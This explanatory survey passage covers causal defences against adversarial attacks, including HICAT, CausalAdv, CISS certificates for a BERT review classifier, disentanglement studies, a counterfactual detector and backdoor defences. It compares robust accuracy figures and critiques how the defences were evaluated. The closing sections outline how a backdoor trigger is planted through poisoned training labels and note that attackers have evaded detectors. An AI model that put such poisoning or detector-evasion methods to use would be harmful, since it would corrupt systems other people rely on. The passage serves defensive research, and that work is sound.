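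Some training methods teach a network to respond to attacked images as it does to inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make it more confident in the correct label. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these alterations draw the network's attention away from the object and towards the background. Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the background's whole contribution from the target response. But when they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for many classes, so some backgrounds evidently help the network classify images.

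Their new method, HICAT, subtracts only a fraction (1 − g)/2 of the contribution, where g is an estimate between −1 for a harmful background and 1 for a helpful one. The estimate does not directly measure the background's causal effect, because it compares the confidence in the correct label for the full image with the confidence for the background alone. Suppose a photograph of a boat gets 60% with the boat and 20% without it. The background then counts as helpful, even if the boat on its own would have scored 90%.

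The next table compares these defences with their closest non-causal or earlier alternatives. All results are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 8/255, and each row uses matching networks.

| Causal defence | Alternative | Robust accuracy of the alternative | Robust accuracy of the causal defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV alone, 2021 | Adversarial training | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| CiiV with adversarial training, 2021 | Adversarial training | 43.2% | 54.2% |
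| CausalAdv, 2021 | Adversarial training | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| CausalAdv based on TRADES, 2021 | TRADES | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| HICAT, 2026 | DHAT | 53.1% | 54.6% |

The only large gain comes from the defence with random masks. CausalAdv and HICAT gain between 1.5 and 2 points, but their results are more trustworthy than that one. Both methods intervene only during training and produce an ordinary network with no random or adaptive steps, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of them.

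CausalAdv also tests an adaptive attack, which adds the defence's training loss to the attacker's objective. This attack reduced accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%, which CausalAdv presents as a sign of genuine robustness. But running the ordinary attack for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced accuracy to 48.05%. The adaptive attack was evidently not strong, so AutoAttack is the better evidence.

Part of HICAT's gain seems to come from judging each background separately. Robust accuracy was 53.0% with fixed weights, 53.7% with one weight per class, and 54.6% with one per image. HICAT also outperformed DHAT on ImageNet, raising robust accuracy from 41.7% to 42.9% under a smaller budget. These are the developers' own results, and independent evaluations of causal defences from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

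Scale has made a much bigger difference than causal terms. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with adversarial training on far more data and computing power. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, HICAT scored 57.6%, against 56.5% for DHAT. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 73.7%, but it is unclear whether a gain of one or two points would survive in a model as strong as Bartoldson and colleagues'.

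### Certificates for word substitutions

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee of robustness instead of a test score. Its example is a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. Professional critics use more jargon and also tend to be harsher, so jargon predicts a negative review. An attacker can make the classifier label a positive review as negative by replacing plain words with jargon.

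The causal remedy is to average over the kinds of reviewer in their overall proportions, without letting the jargon change those proportions:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over n of P(y | x, n) · P(n)

Suppose 20% of reviewers are critics, but a review containing jargon has a 90% chance of being by a critic. Given its content, the review would be negative 70% of the time if a critic wrote it and 40% of the time if someone else did. An ordinary classifier calculates the probability that it is negative as 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67%, so it labels the review negative. The adjusted calculation replaces the 90% with the overall 20%, so that jargon can't influence the prediction through the reviewer's identity. The probability is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%, and the label becomes positive.

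Their system, CISS, doesn't know who wrote each review. It represents all such influences as normal noise and averages over that, which turns the adjustment into randomised smoothing. Words can't take a little noise the way pixels can, so CISS adds it to an internal vector:

1. A small network turns the review into a vector.
2. Interval arithmetic finds a box that contains every vector the attacker could produce by substituting words from a fixed table. The distance to the box's furthest corner is R̂.
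3. Randomised smoothing, applied to the vector with a larger network as the classifier, gives the safe radius R.
4. If R̂ is no larger than R, no combination of substitutions can change the answer.

With a noise level of 1 and 98% of the noisy copies in agreement, R is about 2.05. A review whose vector can move by at most 1.9 therefore gets a certificate, however many words the attacker replaces. Training lowers R̂ and raises R at the same time.

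The table gives the share of reviews that each method classified correctly, either with a certificate or under an attack called ASCC. IBP uses interval arithmetic throughout, and SAFER smooths by substituting words at random. CISS builds on BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, attacked | IMDB, certified | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | – | 50.1% | – | 5.7% |
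| IBP | 83.8% | 84.5% | 68.6% | 74.8% |
| SAFER | 80.6% | 80.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| CISS | 90.6% | 91.7% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

This is the strongest result for any of these defences. The certificate covers every attacker who keeps to the substitution table, including an adaptive one who knows exactly how CISS works. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, based on about 30,000 noisy samples.

The guarantee covers only substitutions in the table, which lists words with similar vectors. Zhao and colleagues also tried attacks that rewrote sentences or inserted and deleted words as well as substituting them. CISS classified 81% to 83% of Yelp reviews and 74% of IMDB reviews correctly, about 7 points more than the next best method, but these results cover only the attacks they tried. The proof is the geometric one behind all randomised smoothing and would be just as valid if the noise represented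 no confounder, so the certificate isn't evidence for the causal argument that motivated the design.

### Does separating causes from context help?

Most of these systems split their internal representation into a causal part and a remainder. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models*, measured how well networks separate these parts and whether better separation correlates with robustness. They trained four designs (CausalAdv, deep CAMA without adaptation, CaaM and DICE) on three image datasets each. They measured separation as one minus the distance correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if the parts are independent and 0 if they are fully dependent. They then attacked all 12 networks with seven variants of FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

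The designs' average separation ranged from 0.13 for CaaM to 0.92 for deep CAMA. Networks with better separation lost less accuracy under attack; the correlation between separation and accuracy loss was −0.82. Ness and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that separation helps.

The loss of accuracy is a misleading measure, though, because a classifier with low accuracy to begin with can't lose much. On CIFAR-100, deep CAMA's accuracy fell 6 points, from 15.2% to 9.2%, while CausalAdv's fell almost 29 points, from 52.4% to 23.7%. By this measure deep CAMA is more robust, but CausalAdv classified more than twice as many attacked images correctly. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.43 and not statistically significant.

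Much of the result also depends on one design, CaaM, which had the worst separation on average. CaaM was built to recognise objects in unusual settings and was trained on neither attacked nor shifted images, whereas CausalAdv and DICE were trained on PGD examples and deep CAMA on shifted images. Without CaaM's three networks, the correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.48, which isn't significant for the remaining nine networks. The original correlation may therefore partly reflect that networks trained for robustness are more robust than those that weren't.

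Ness and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from four designs and three simple datasets, and note that other researchers might have chosen different internal signals to represent the causal and non-causal parts. In one DICE training run, after a certain point, separation kept improving while robustness declined. A better experiment would take a single design, vary only the strength of the term that enforces separation, and measure accuracy under attack at each setting.

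### Detecting an attack by intervening

A defender can also leave the network as it is and look for signs of an attack by intervening on its internal features. CausAdv, a detector unrelated to CausalAdv despite the similar name, applies a counterfactual test to image networks. It removes the filters in the last convolutional layer one at a time and records how much each removal changes the probability of the predicted class. When the network labels an ordinary picture "dog", the prediction should depend on the filters that usually matter for dogs. If it depends on an unusual set of filters, the detector can flag the image as a possible attack.

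These interventions are real experiments, since the defender controls the network and can repeat them. They show what caused the network's answer, but not whether the answer is right. An unusual pattern may come from an attack or from an unaltered photo of an unusual dog. Detectors also have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detection methods. A convincing evaluation therefore has to go beyond standard attacks and include an attacker who tries to fool the network and the detector together.

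Backdoor attacks fit the confounding account better than ordinary adversarial examples do. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and gives them a label of their choice. The trained network then behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. The attacker's decision to poison an image is a known confounder, not a hypothesized one, because it causes both the trigger and the label.

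This suggests two defences. If the defender suspects a particular pattern, they can add it to clean images of many kinds and see whether the prediction changes to the same label each time. This tests the trigger's effect directly. The second defence works during training and doesn't require a suspected pattern. Networks often learn a trigger faster than the real features of an object, so the defender trains one network briefly to capture such shortcuts, then trains a second whose internal representation shares as little information as possible with the first. But some features that are easy to learn are also useful, and a defence that discards them all makes the network less accurate on clean images, a weakness that Luo and colleagues also found in DHAT.
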